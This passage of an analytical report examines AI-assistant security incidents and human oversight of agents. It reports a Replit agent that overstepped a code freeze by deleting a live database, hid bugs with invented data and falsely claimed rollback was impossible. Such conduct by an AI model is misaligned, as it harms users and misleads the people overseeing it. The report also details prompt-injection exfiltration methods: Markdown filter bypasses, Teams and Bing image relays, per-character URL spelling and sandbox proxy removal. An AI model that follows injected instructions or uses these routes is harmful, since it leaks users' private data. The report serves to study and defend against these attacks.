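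The email was long enough that Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics. The researchers did not have to bypass any defence at this step, because Copilot searched outsiders' emails as well as internal documents. The severity score of 9.3 reflects what an attacker could do, but Ravia gives no success rate, so the chance that a given email would work on a given employee is unknown.

### Private material enters the same prompt

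Suppose the employee asks about a confidential project. Copilot combines the question, the internal project files and the attacker's passage in a single prompt. The passage contains an instruction to pick out the most sensitive information in that prompt.

Microsoft's access controls did not prevent this, because the employee was entitled to read every file that Copilot retrieved. The controls limited which documents Copilot could open for the employee, but not what an outsider's text could make it do with them afterwards. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. It is an example of the confusable deputy that David C describes.

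The attack could leak anything in the prompt, including earlier messages in the conversation, retrieved files and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the employee and the organisation. The prompt contains only some of what the employee can open, but an email that stays in the mailbox may be retrieved again when the employee asks about something else, and could then leak the contents of that prompt too.

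Reddy and Gujral propose that Copilot answer from internal sources by default and include outside material only when the user asks for it. This would have stopped EchoLeak before any data moved. It would also make Copilot less useful, since a project summary would leave out the client's emails unless the employee remembered to ask for them. Ravia believes no setting available to administrators at the time could have prevented the attack. Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications.

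### A link or an image carries it out

Copilot could not send email, but its answers could contain links. When a browser requests a web address, the server can record the whole address, including any text added after the page name. The attacker's email therefore asked for a link to the attacker's server with the sensitive information written into the address.

Microsoft had anticipated this, and Copilot removed external links from its answers. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation that allows a link's address to go either directly after the linked words, which is the usual form, or on a separate line. Microsoft's filter missed links with the address on a separate line. The researchers therefore had a working attack, but it required the employee to click the link.

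Using an image removed the need for a click, because a browser fetches images automatically when it displays an answer. The same alternative notation got the image past the filter. But Microsoft's Content Security Policy lists the domains from which the browser may load images, and the attacker's server wasn't on the list, so the browser blocked the request.

The list included many of Microsoft's own domains, and some hosted services that would fetch any address they received. The researchers first found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing product, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a service in Teams that didn't require this. The browser made a permitted request to Teams, which then requested an attacker's address containing the stolen data. The policy failed because it restricted only the browser's connections, and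 the Teams service could connect almost anywhere.

The email also asked its reader not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the sources for its answer. Reddy and Gujral say the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image. The transfer took place as the answer appeared on the screen, and nobody had a chance to approve or stop it.

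### ReLeak: three more exits from Copilot

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. Reddy and Gujral report that the changes included stripping images and the overlooked type of link from incoming external content. They also list eight defences and mark which steps of the attack each would block. According to their table, strict limits on image loading would stop the automatic leak, but labelling outside text as untrusted would not stop it on its own. They mention "our tests" in a note to the table but state elsewhere that they ran no experiments, so the marks are predictions.

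In September 2025 the network security company Cato Networks bought Aim Security, and the research team became Cato AI Labs. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced that the team had found three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the team used AI agents to write and test malicious prompts.

All three attacks begin much as EchoLeak did, with an email that the employee need not open. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* quotes Cato's finding that Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed one "presented as a routine business requirement". More than a year after EchoLeak, disguising an injection as office business still worked. The three attacks differ in how the data leaves:

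- **An image fetched through Bing.** Copilot puts the data in an image's address, and Microsoft's search engine requests that address from the attacker's server. The method is the same as EchoLeak's, with a different Microsoft service as the relay.
- **A generated document.** Copilot creates a file containing a link with the data in it and saves it to Microsoft's online storage. A background service that processes new files then visits the link. The researchers made this work with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, the leak can happen after the conversation has ended.
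- **Code run by Copilot.** Copilot can write and run programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that, according to Microsoft's documentation, blocks outgoing network traffic. Settings inside the sandbox directed programs to use an intermediary for their connections. Copilot could remove those settings, after which a program could connect directly to the internet.

TechRadar names Teams as the relay for the image, while Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico name Bing. TechRadar also presents the limit on image loading as Microsoft's response to EchoLeak, but Ravia's team had already encountered that limit in early 2025. The limit applied only to the browser, and the document and code attacks bypassed the browser by using features that run on Microsoft's servers.

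Other researchers had found similar ways to extract data earlier in 2026. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, describes one that the security company Varonis discovered in the enterprise version of Copilot. The victim had to click a link to a real Microsoft address, and the link contained an instruction for Copilot. Microsoft's safeguard turned Copilot's answer into plain text so that the browser wouldn't load images from it. But SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails* explains that this happened only once the answer was complete, after the browser had already requested the image. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* reports that the request went through Bing's image search.

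Bing served as a relay in an attack that Varonis published in June 2026 and in another that Cato reported to Microsoft that summer. The two attacks may have used different Bing functions, but the first should have prompted Microsoft to check every Bing service that fetches outside addresses.

In February 2026 the data security company Rubrik had already reported ChatMate, an attack in which instructions hidden in a document made Copilot break out of its code sandbox and open a two-way channel to the attacker. According to HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*, the sandbox had no internet access by design, but the machine it ran on did. Microsoft fixed the flaw in April and paid Rubrik $48,000.

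### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent: a fix and its bypass in ChatGPT

Radware's researchers found both the original flaw in OpenAI's Deep Research and a way around its fix. *ShadowLeak* describes the original attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that gathers material from several sources and writes a report. The attack worked when a user had connected the agent to Gmail and allowed it to browse the web. An attacker sent an email with instructions in tiny or white-on-white text, which the user wouldn't notice but the agent would read. When the user next asked for research involving the inbox, the agent added private data to a web address and opened it.

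EchoLeak used the victim's browser, but here the request came from OpenAI's own servers, so only OpenAI could have blocked it. An employer monitoring its network would have seen nothing unusual, and limiting what the browser could load would have had no effect.

Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes how OpenAI stopped ShadowLeak. After the fix, ChatGPT could open a web address only exactly as it had received it, even if instructed to add something, so the agent could no longer write a password or a customer's name into an address.

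Zvika Babo, a researcher at the security company Radware, got around the rule with an attack called ZombieAgent. The attacker's email supplied a set of complete web addresses, each standing for one character. ChatGPT found the private data and spelled it out to the attacker's server by opening the matching addresses in order, without altering any of them.

The fix failed because an attacker can learn information from which address the model opens. If the model can choose among *N* addresses on the attacker's server, each choice carries up to log₂ *N* bits. With one address for each of the 26 letters, the ten digits and the space, *N* is 37, and each request carries up to about 5.2 bits. Even with a single address, the attacker can learn the answer to a yes-or-no question from whether the model opens it.

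Babo's method took more work than ShadowLeak. To keep the characters in order, the attacker needed a separate address for each possible character in each position. A ten-character secret would require 370 prepared addresses and ten requests, while ShadowLeak could have sent it in one request. ChatGPT also converted the text to lower case before sending it, so a password would lose its capitalisation, although a numeric login code would arrive intact. None of this is much of an obstacle, since a short program can generate the addresses.

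Babo also showed how an attacker could continue the leak in later conversations and spread the attack to more victims. Radware's *ZombieAgent* notes that ChatGPT's memory, which stores information from conversations, is on by default.

OpenAI's next fix was broader. aggregoctt's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, apparently a copy of a press article, reports that ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user has typed it into the chat. This would block addresses an attacker had just created. The rule's strength depends on how hard it is to get a page into the index, because an attacker with enough indexed pages could again use a different page to stand for each character of the stolen data.

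The only claim of real victims comes from the OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, which states that thefts occurred before OpenAI fixed the flaw. An AI system wrote that summary, and Infosecurity Magazine's account of Radware's research describes only demonstrations. Because there is no named victim or other evidence of theft, ZombieAgent is best classed as a demonstration.

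### Does closing an exit leave the cause in place?

The table lists the attacks in the order researchers reported them, except for SearchLeak, which is placed by publication date. SearchLeak required a click, and ChatMate required the victim to upload a document. The other four needed only an email and ordinary use of the assistant.

| Attack | Product | How data left | Reported | Fixed | Source for dates |
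|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Image request relayed by Teams | January 2025 | May 2025 | Reddy and Gujral |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT Deep Research | Data added to a web address | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | ThaiCERT |
| ZombieAgent | ChatGPT | Prepared addresses, one per character | September 2025 | Mid-December 2025 | Infosecurity Magazine |
| ChatMate | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Channel out of the code sandbox | February 2026 | April 2026 | HeadTopics |
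| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise | Image request relayed by Bing | Published June 2026 | By June 2026 | Taler |
| ReLeak (three flaws) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Bing, generated files, code sandbox | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September to 15 November 2026 | Punto Informatico |

The dates for ShadowLeak come from ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). Ynetnews' *Israeli firm uncovers ChatGPT vulnerability that leaks data without a click* adds that OpenAI confirmed the fix on 3 September 2025. Babo reported the way around the fix that month.

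Willison explains that such attacks work because the product combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. People buy an office assistant mainly because it can use private data and read other people's messages, so vendors mostly try to stop it from sending data out. The argument against this approach is that the model will still follow the next attacker's instructions, and someone will find another way to get the data out.

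Both sequences fit that argument. OpenAI's first fix changed how ChatGPT could open addresses, and ZombieAgent worked within the new rule. At Microsoft, ReLeak's injection succeeded with the same kind of disguise as EchoLeak's, and Copilot's newer abilities provided more ways to send data out. Cato's researchers concluded that Microsoft had made "too little progress". Cato sells protection for AI systems, but the fact that the disguise worked again supports the researchers' criticism.

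Blocking the routes by which data leaves may still work, since each failed defence covered only one: a particular way of writing a link, connections made by the browser, or changes to an address. A stricter design would block every outgoing request whose destination or content the model can influence, whichever component makes it, unless the destination is on a short list of servers that do not forward requests. This would have stopped the data leaving in EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and all three ReLeak attacks, but it would also break useful features, including web browsing and previews of linked pages.

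Blocking all outgoing data would not prevent every harm from injections. For example, the phishing emails that Barracuda found could make an assistant describe a malicious message as legitimate without leaking any private data.

### The case for patching

Vendors can reply that this is how security is supposed to work. Researchers found all of these flaws and reported them privately, and the vendors fixed them. Because Copilot and ChatGPT run on their makers' servers, a fix can protect every customer at once, without thousands of companies having to install an update. Rewards such as Rubrik's $48,000 also encourage people to report the flaws they find.

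EchoLeak remained open for about four months after it was reported, and ShadowLeak for about seven weeks. According to Punto Informatico's dates, each ReLeak fix came between 28 and 109 days after the report. If criminals had found the same flaws independently, they could have used them during those periods and for an unknown time before the reports.

Each fix also makes an attack more work. After OpenAI's first fix, an attacker had to spell data out one character at a time, and after its second, prepared links were no longer enough. Criminals may give up on an attack that is still possible if stealing passwords by other means is easier. The article that aggregoctt copied compares the cycle of attacks and fixes to SQL injection, which also keeps coming back but, unlike these attacks, has a reliable remedy.

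There is only weak evidence that attacks on Copilot have become harder. Unlike EchoLeak, SearchLeak needed a click, but ReLeak did not. Cato found three separate ways to get data out, each sufficient on its own. AI agents may also be making new ones easier to find, since Cato used agents to generate and test its prompts. The lack of known victims is only partly reassuring, because these attacks were designed so that the user would notice nothing, ShadowLeak bypassed the employer's network, and Copilot's own audit records could be incomplete.

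### Evidence that would decide between them

The most direct evidence would come from measuring, after each fix, how often the assistant follows an injected instruction and how often private data then gets out. If only the second rate fell, the vendor would have blocked a way for data to leave without making the assistant any better at resisting injected instructions. Microsoft and OpenAI could run this test on their own products, using new attacks each time so that the results did not merely reflect defences against familiar wording.

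A team like Cato's could also measure whether attacks are taking more time and money to develop by publishing the hours and computing costs behind each working attack, including failed attempts. If these rose over several rounds of fixes, that would support the vendors. The dates in the table don't show whether attacks are getting harder, because they depend on when researchers chose to look. ZombieAgent followed a fix within weeks and ReLeak followed one after more than a year, but that doesn't mean Copilot's fix was better.

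A vendor could also test the stricter design by blocking all outgoing requests that the model can influence, then inviting researchers to attack the product for a year. If they found no way to get data out, blocking these requests would have proved a workable defence against data theft, even if the model still followed injected instructions.

Microsoft may be able to check for victims, because EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the Bing version of ReLeak all relayed data through its own services. If it kept records of the addresses those services fetched, it could search them for requests resembling the attacks and publish the period covered, the search criteria and the number of matches. A confirmed theft from before a fix would show that criminals had sometimes found a flaw before the researchers did.

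## Cline and Replit: AI agents acting without a human check

An AI office assistant that follows a stranger's instructions can leak what it reads. An agent that runs commands can also change or delete things, so it matters more whether a person checks each command first. Nobody did in two well-documented incidents, one a security compromise and the other an accident. In February 2026 someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding tool, after a flaw in the project's bug-sorting agent had made it possible for outsiders to obtain the project's publishing credentials. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database even though he had told it not to change anything.

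### The agent that sorted Cline's bug reports

Developers use Cline as an extension to their code editor or as a command-line program. The project keeps its code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an "issue", a public bug report. On 21 December 2025 Cline's maintainers added an automated job that used Anthropic's model Claude to analyse and respond to each new issue. *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident, explains that the job also let Claude run shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer (Rizwan, 2026).

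The job put each issue's title straight into Claude's prompt, so a stranger could write instructions in a title and Claude might carry them out on the machine that ran the job. Rizwan compares this to giving every GitHub user access to the shell.

The job had no permission to change Cline's code. But it shared a store of saved files with another job, which published a test version of Cline every night. Someone who controlled the first job could plant files in the store, and the second job would load them while it held the credentials for publishing Cline. The security researcher Adnan Khan found this flaw in late December. Writing as adnanthekhan in *Clinejection*, he points out that the credentials for the test version could also publish the version everyone else used. Cline had recently announced that it had reached five million installations.

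Khan tried the injection on a copy of the project, and Claude followed it every time. He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private channel and by email, then tried to reach the company three more times. Cline acted only after he published his findings on 9 February, and removed the job within 30 minutes. By then the flaw had been open for 50 days, 39 of them after Khan's first report.

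Cline then replaced its credentials, but staff deleted the wrong access token for npm, the public registry from which developers install the command-line program. The exposed token stayed active. Staff checked a management page that listed no active tokens, but the page didn't display this one. On 10 February an anonymous emailer told Khan that they had Cline credentials that still worked. Khan passed the warning to Cline, which told him the next day that it had revoked every old token.

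### The unauthorised release

According to the security advisory, GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), someone used the npm token to publish Cline version 2.3.0 at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the bad one as withdrawn at 11:30, about eight hours after it had appeared.

Version 2.3.0 of Cline contained the same program as the previous release, plus one command that installed another program, OpenClaw. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads of this version. Likhith's employer, StepSecurity, monitors software releases, and its system flagged this one after 14 minutes. An automated process had published Cline's earlier releases with a signed record of their origin, but version 2.3.0 came from an ordinary user account and had no such record.

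OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer with wide access to files and commands. The advisory rates the incident as low severity, and Rizwan says OpenClaw poses no security risk. Likhith calls it dangerous to install without consent because it can read stored credentials and keep running in the background. He also cites a serious flaw in OpenClaw, but it affected versions before 2026.1.29, and the command installed the latest version. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

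The known damage is an unwanted program on up to about 4,000 machines. Cline found no theft of user data and no unauthorised release of its editor extensions. The low rating reflects what the intruder chose to install. With the same token, they could have published a program that stole passwords from every developer who downloaded it.

### How far the evidence links the injection to the release

Cline has confirmed the flaw and the misuse of its token. Rizwan describes how an attacker could have stolen the token through the bug-sorting agent, but he doesn't say that whoever published version 2.3.0 got it that way. Khan found odd failures in the nightly publishing job between 31 January and 3 February that tampering with the saved files would cause. He could not tell how the intruder had got in, and he writes only that the publisher had "presumably" exploited the same flaw.

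*Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise*, published after the release, identifies an issue from 28 January as the confirmed entry point. The issue's title used the same injection as Khan's test, which suggests that the attacker had found Khan's test copy before Khan announced the flaw. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), a forensic report also published after the release, attributes both the credential theft and the release to the same person.

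The forensic report dates the theft to 10:51 p.m. Eastern time on 27 January, which is 3:51 a.m. UTC on 28 January. According to Khan, the publishing job ran at about 2 a.m. UTC. If the attacker used the route he describes, they could not have stolen the job's credentials until its next run, almost a day later. The reported time is probably when the issue was opened, before the theft.

A draft of the forensic report, in mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* (2026), leaves open whether the account that sent the injection also published the release or whether a third person had obtained the stolen token. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* states only that an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the agent. The sender of the anonymous email was right that the npm token still worked, so an outsider probably held it a week before the release. Theft through the injection is the most likely explanation,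 but the publisher's identity remains unknown.

According to the forensic report, the harmless payload is consistent with a researcher's demonstration, but the publisher still put software on strangers' machines without permission. If the injection did supply the token, this was a prompt injection attack with real victims, unlike EchoLeak and its successors.

### Replit: a freeze that existed only in the prompt

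Replit runs a website where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent, a practice called vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, an investor and founder of the business-software community SaaStr, spent nine days in July 2025 building an application there. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that by 17 July he was complaining that the agent covered up bugs with invented data and reports.

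Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, and his directions included the words "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the live database. According to SaaStr's own account, 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records were lost, and the agent had failed to follow eleven warnings in capital letters.

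The agent ran the destructive commands after some database queries had returned nothing. When Lemkin asked why, it replied that it had "panicked". This reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain its earlier output generates more text. The same conversation included a claim that the agent had destroyed months of work, although Lemkin had started building the application only the week before.

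SaaStr hadn't realised that its development and live versions used the same database. It also couldn't enforce a freeze on Replit's platform at the time. Lemkin could ask the agent to stop making changes, but nothing outside the model would reject a change the agent made anyway.

The agent also falsely told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier saved state, was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. LatestLY reproduces Lemkin's later post saying that the rollback had worked. The Stack noted that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent lacked access to the right internal documents. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could restore. He told Fortune (2025) that he now knew to challenge such an answer.

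On 20 July, Masad publicly called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit would automatically give each application separate databases for development and live use. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that this began as a beta test, with all users due to receive it within weeks. Replit also promised better rollbacks, gave the agent access to its documentation, and started work on a mode in which users could discuss plans with the agent without letting it change anything. According to NDTV, Masad offered Lemkin a refund and promised to investigate the causes.

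Replit now documents that the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while the published application uses its own. SaaStr thought this separation would have prevented the deletion. It was less impressed by the planning mode, which lets users talk to the agent safely but doesn't lock the code during a freeze.

### The cheapest check in each case

| | Cline | Replit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision that nobody reviewed | Running a command from a stranger's bug report | Running destructive commands on a database |
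| Access that made it harmful | The shell, and files shared with a job that held publishing credentials | The live database, with power to delete from it |
| Human approval that supposedly applied | Maintainers approved production releases | The user approved every change |
| Why it did not help | The npm token could publish without going through that approval | The rule was only text for the model to read |
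| Cheapest check | Removing the shell from the agent's list of tools | Giving the agent a separate database |

Both projects already had a rule that required a person's consent, but in each case the system could act without that consent. Cline told Khan that its approval requirement had helped to reduce the risk. That may be true for releases that went through the normal process, but someone with the token could bypass it.

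In both cases, the easiest check was a limit on the agent's access. An agent that sorts bug reports needs to read them and perhaps label them, and Khan recommended limiting it to about that. A maintainer could have approved each of its commands, but issues arrive at all hours, and the project had added the agent to save people that work. Cline eventually removed the agent and says any replacement will have read-only access and no shell.

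The intruder may already have had the token by 9 February, in which case changing the agent's tools would have come too late. The easiest check at that point was to test whether the old token still worked. Cline now requires staff to run this test whenever they revoke a credential. It has also stopped using long-lived npm tokens, so the automated process is the only way to publish.

### What an approval rate can show

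Many agents ask for permission before they act. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, put the figure at 97%.

These figures don't prove that users are careless. If 97 out of 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 of them. By comparison, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently read at least some of what the agent shows them, though a developer may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous.

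Users' settings are clearer evidence that they find the requests a burden. By June 2026, about half of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The 97% figure therefore covers only the requests that users still saw.

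### Dangerous commands planted among harmless ones

Testing whether reviewers pay attention requires a request that they ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect on the computer.

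Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, decides whether each action may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

In Anthropic's figures, the classifier missed 116 commands, six of which the testers had refused. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. In practice, people might do better if they reviewed only the commands the classifier had approved, because they would see fewer requests and have more reason to read each one.

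The 13.6% figure warrants caution. Anthropic was using the study to justify switching its customers to auto mode. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have cared less than a developer working on a live product, although knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. The drop during long sessions could also have more than one cause, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. An independent team could settle much of this by planting commands in developers' work on their own projects, with safeguards to keep the commands from running.

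Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own settings, and those who approve commands by hand may do so because their work is riskier, so the gap doesn't show what would happen if they switched to auto mode.

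### A model as the reviewer

Replacing the person with a classifier removes fatigue but introduces other errors. In an earlier test by Anthropic, the classifier missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

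In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Lemkin's instructions were much clearer, so a classifier that checked each command against them would have had a good chance of stopping the deletion.

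Cline's case would have been harder for Anthropic's classifier. The classifier doesn't read the web pages and files the agent opens, so an injection in one of them cannot influence its decision. But it does read the user's messages and treats them as the record of what the user wants. Cline's job put the stranger's title in the same message as the maintainers' instructions, so the classifier would probably have treated both as coming from the user. Its default rules cover running code from outside projects, but its decision also depends on whether the user asked for the action.

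Newer models may be less likely to follow such an instruction than Claude Opus 4.5, which Cline used. In July 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, tried 72 indirect injections ten times each on three later Claude models. None succeeded in auto mode, and an average of only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks off, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models. The testers had refined their attacks against an older model, so attacks adapted to the newer ones might succeed more often.

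Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, although it found that people catch one dangerous command in seven. The advice makes sense if developers read a single important change more carefully than testers read their fiftieth request of the day, but the study did not measure that.

### Reviewing only what nobody can undo

A common proposal is to require human approval only for irreversible actions. The agent edits files and runs tests without interruption, and the system saves copies so that people can undo the agent's mistakes. A person then sees perhaps three requests a day instead of a hundred and has time to consider them. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes such a backup system, which automatically saves the code, files, conversation and any connected databases as the agent works.

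Deciding in advance which actions are irreversible is difficult. Lemkin's agent described a deletion as permanent when he could reverse it with Replit's own tools. Treating a reversible action as permanent leads only to an unnecessary request for approval, as long as nobody abandons the data. The opposite mistake is more serious, and Cline's setup made it easy to make. Commands in the bug-sorting job might have looked easy to undo because the job ran on a temporary machine, but the files it shared with the publishing job outlasted that machine, and deleting the machine would not have recovered a copied token.

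EchoLeak is another example, since loading an image looks harmless even when its address contains private data. Whether an action is reversible therefore depends on where its effects go as well as on the command itself. A cautious rule would treat an action as irreversible if it sends data out, uses a powerful credential, or writes to a place that a more trusted system reads. But that rule covers many everyday actions, so the number of requests starts to rise again.

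Reducing the number of requests may not be enough either. Even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands. If people paid only that much attention to rare requests, most irreversible mistakes would still get through. The proposal works only if people read a rare, important request much more carefully than the first routine ones of the day. The rejection rate for plans gives some reason to expect this, but testing it directly would mean planting dangerous actions among a handful of high-stakes requests.

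### What a reviewer needs

The content of approval requests probably matters as much as their number. A reviewer who is shown a raw database command has to work out what it will do. A better request to Lemkin would have said that the action would delete 2,402 records from the live database, and given the time of the last restorable copy. The database and the platform should supply those facts rather than the agent, because Lemkin's agent was wrong about whether the data could be recovered. Anthropic takes a similar precaution by withholding Claude's own messages from its classifier, because Claude might generate a persuasive justification for a bad action.

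The system also has to wait for a person's answer before it acts. A freeze works if the database rejects changes until an authorised person lifts it, whatever the agent's prompt contains. Release approval works if the registry rejects unapproved releases. When nobody is available, as when Cline's agent handled an issue overnight, the action should remain pending. Similarly, when Claude Code's auto mode runs without a user present, it ends the session after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total.

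Finally, an operator can test its reviewers as Anthropic did, by occasionally planting a dangerous request that does nothing if someone approves it. Ten tests would give only a rough result, since a reviewer who catches half of dangerous requests could easily catch two or eight out of ten. Results from several months would be more useful. If the catch rate stays low, taking the permission away from the agent will probably help more than telling the reviewer to concentrate.

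## Salesloft Drift: access tokens stolen from an AI chat product

One stolen token let someone publish software to every user of Cline's command-line program. In August 2025 an attacker also used stolen tokens, these from an AI chat product called Drift, to copy customer records from many other companies. Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, makes Drift. Businesses put its chat assistant on their websites to answer visitors and connect likely buyers with a salesperson.

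Many of these businesses had connected Drift to Salesforce, an online service where companies keep records of their customers, sales and support requests. The tokens already gave access, so the attacker did not have to trick the assistant or find a flaw in Salesforce.

### Why a chat assistant held the tokens

An assistant needs access to Salesforce to recognise a returning customer or to record a conversation there for the sales team. A business grants this access through OAuth, a standard for issuing access tokens. An administrator logs in to Salesforce and approves the connection once. Salesforce then issues Drift an access token and a refresh token that Drift can exchange for new access tokens as the old ones expire. Drift can then connect without anyone logging in again.

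A thief with these tokens gets the same access without needing a password or login code, because the administrator already logged in to approve the connection. Salesloft stored its customers' tokens in Drift's AWS environment, so someone who broke in there could open many companies' Salesforce records without attacking those companies directly.

### From Salesloft's code to its customers' records

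Salesloft's security notices page, the *Trust Center*, includes the results of an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which dated the start of the intrusion to 22 March 2025. Between March and June the intruder used Salesloft's GitHub account to download code, add a guest user and set up automated jobs. They then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens. In September 2025 CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account, and Salesloft's later summary of Mandiant's work doesn't explain it either.

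*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), written for Google's Threat Intelligence Group, reports that the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from numerous companies' Salesforce systems between 8 August and at least 18 August. The attacker looked at customer accounts, sales opportunities, support cases and the people who used each system. In one query, the attacker requested users' names, email addresses, phone numbers, job titles and last login times.

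Larsen and colleagues believe the attacker mainly wanted credentials. After exporting the data, the attacker searched it for passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a cloud database service. Support cases are a good place to look for these because customers sometimes paste a key or log file into a request for help.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens, 151 days after the intruder's first known activity and 12 days after the first known use of the tokens on Salesforce.

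Google knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025), but not all of these were confirmed thefts. The Record reported that Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks had confirmed the theft of information about their customers. All three sell security products, as do several of the other companies named since. This may be because their expertise did not protect them from a breach at a supplier, because security companies are more willing than others to admit a breach, or both.

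### The first advice to customers

Salesloft at first underestimated the breach, telling customers that it affected only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in Drift, or connected to it, as potentially compromised.

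Salesloft's first notice also asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would have created new tokens. Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs until 5 September, when Salesloft took Drift offline. A customer who followed the advice promptly may therefore have given a new token to a system the intruder could still reach. Salesloft reported no sign of continuing theft, and Salesforce soon disabled the connection on its side. Still, a supplier should confirm that an intruder is gone before asking customers for new credentials.

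Salesloft could invalidate all the OAuth tokens itself by changing the keys it used to identify Drift to other services. But some customers had connected Drift to other products with API keys that they managed themselves, and Salesloft had to ask them to revoke those keys in the other products.

### Five days inside Cloudflare's Salesforce records

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure and security company, used its own records to publish a detailed account of the theft. It managed customer support in Salesforce and used Drift to let website visitors contact it. The table follows the attacker's actions and adds signs that Cloudflare could have monitored for.

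| Time in August 2025 (UTC) | What the attacker did | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 9th, 11:51 | Tested a Cloudflare API token, which was invalid | A secret-scanning program checking a token |
| 12th, 22:14 | Logged in to Salesforce with Drift's credential and listed the types of record | Drift's credential in use from an unfamiliar address |
| 13th, 19:33 | Examined how support cases were structured and retrieved case data | A broad query for support cases |
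| 14th, 00:17 to 11:09 | Counted accounts, contacts and users, studied how staff handled cases, and checked the limits on automated requests | Hours of exploratory queries |
| 16th, 19:28 | Counted the support cases | The same unfamiliar address returning |
| 17th, 11:11 to 11:15 | Exported the text of the cases from a new address, then deleted the export job | A bulk export followed by a deletion |

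Cloudflare does not know where the token tested on 9 August came from, but suggests that the attacker may have found it in data stolen from another Drift customer. If so, the attacker was already using one company's records to try to get into another's systems.

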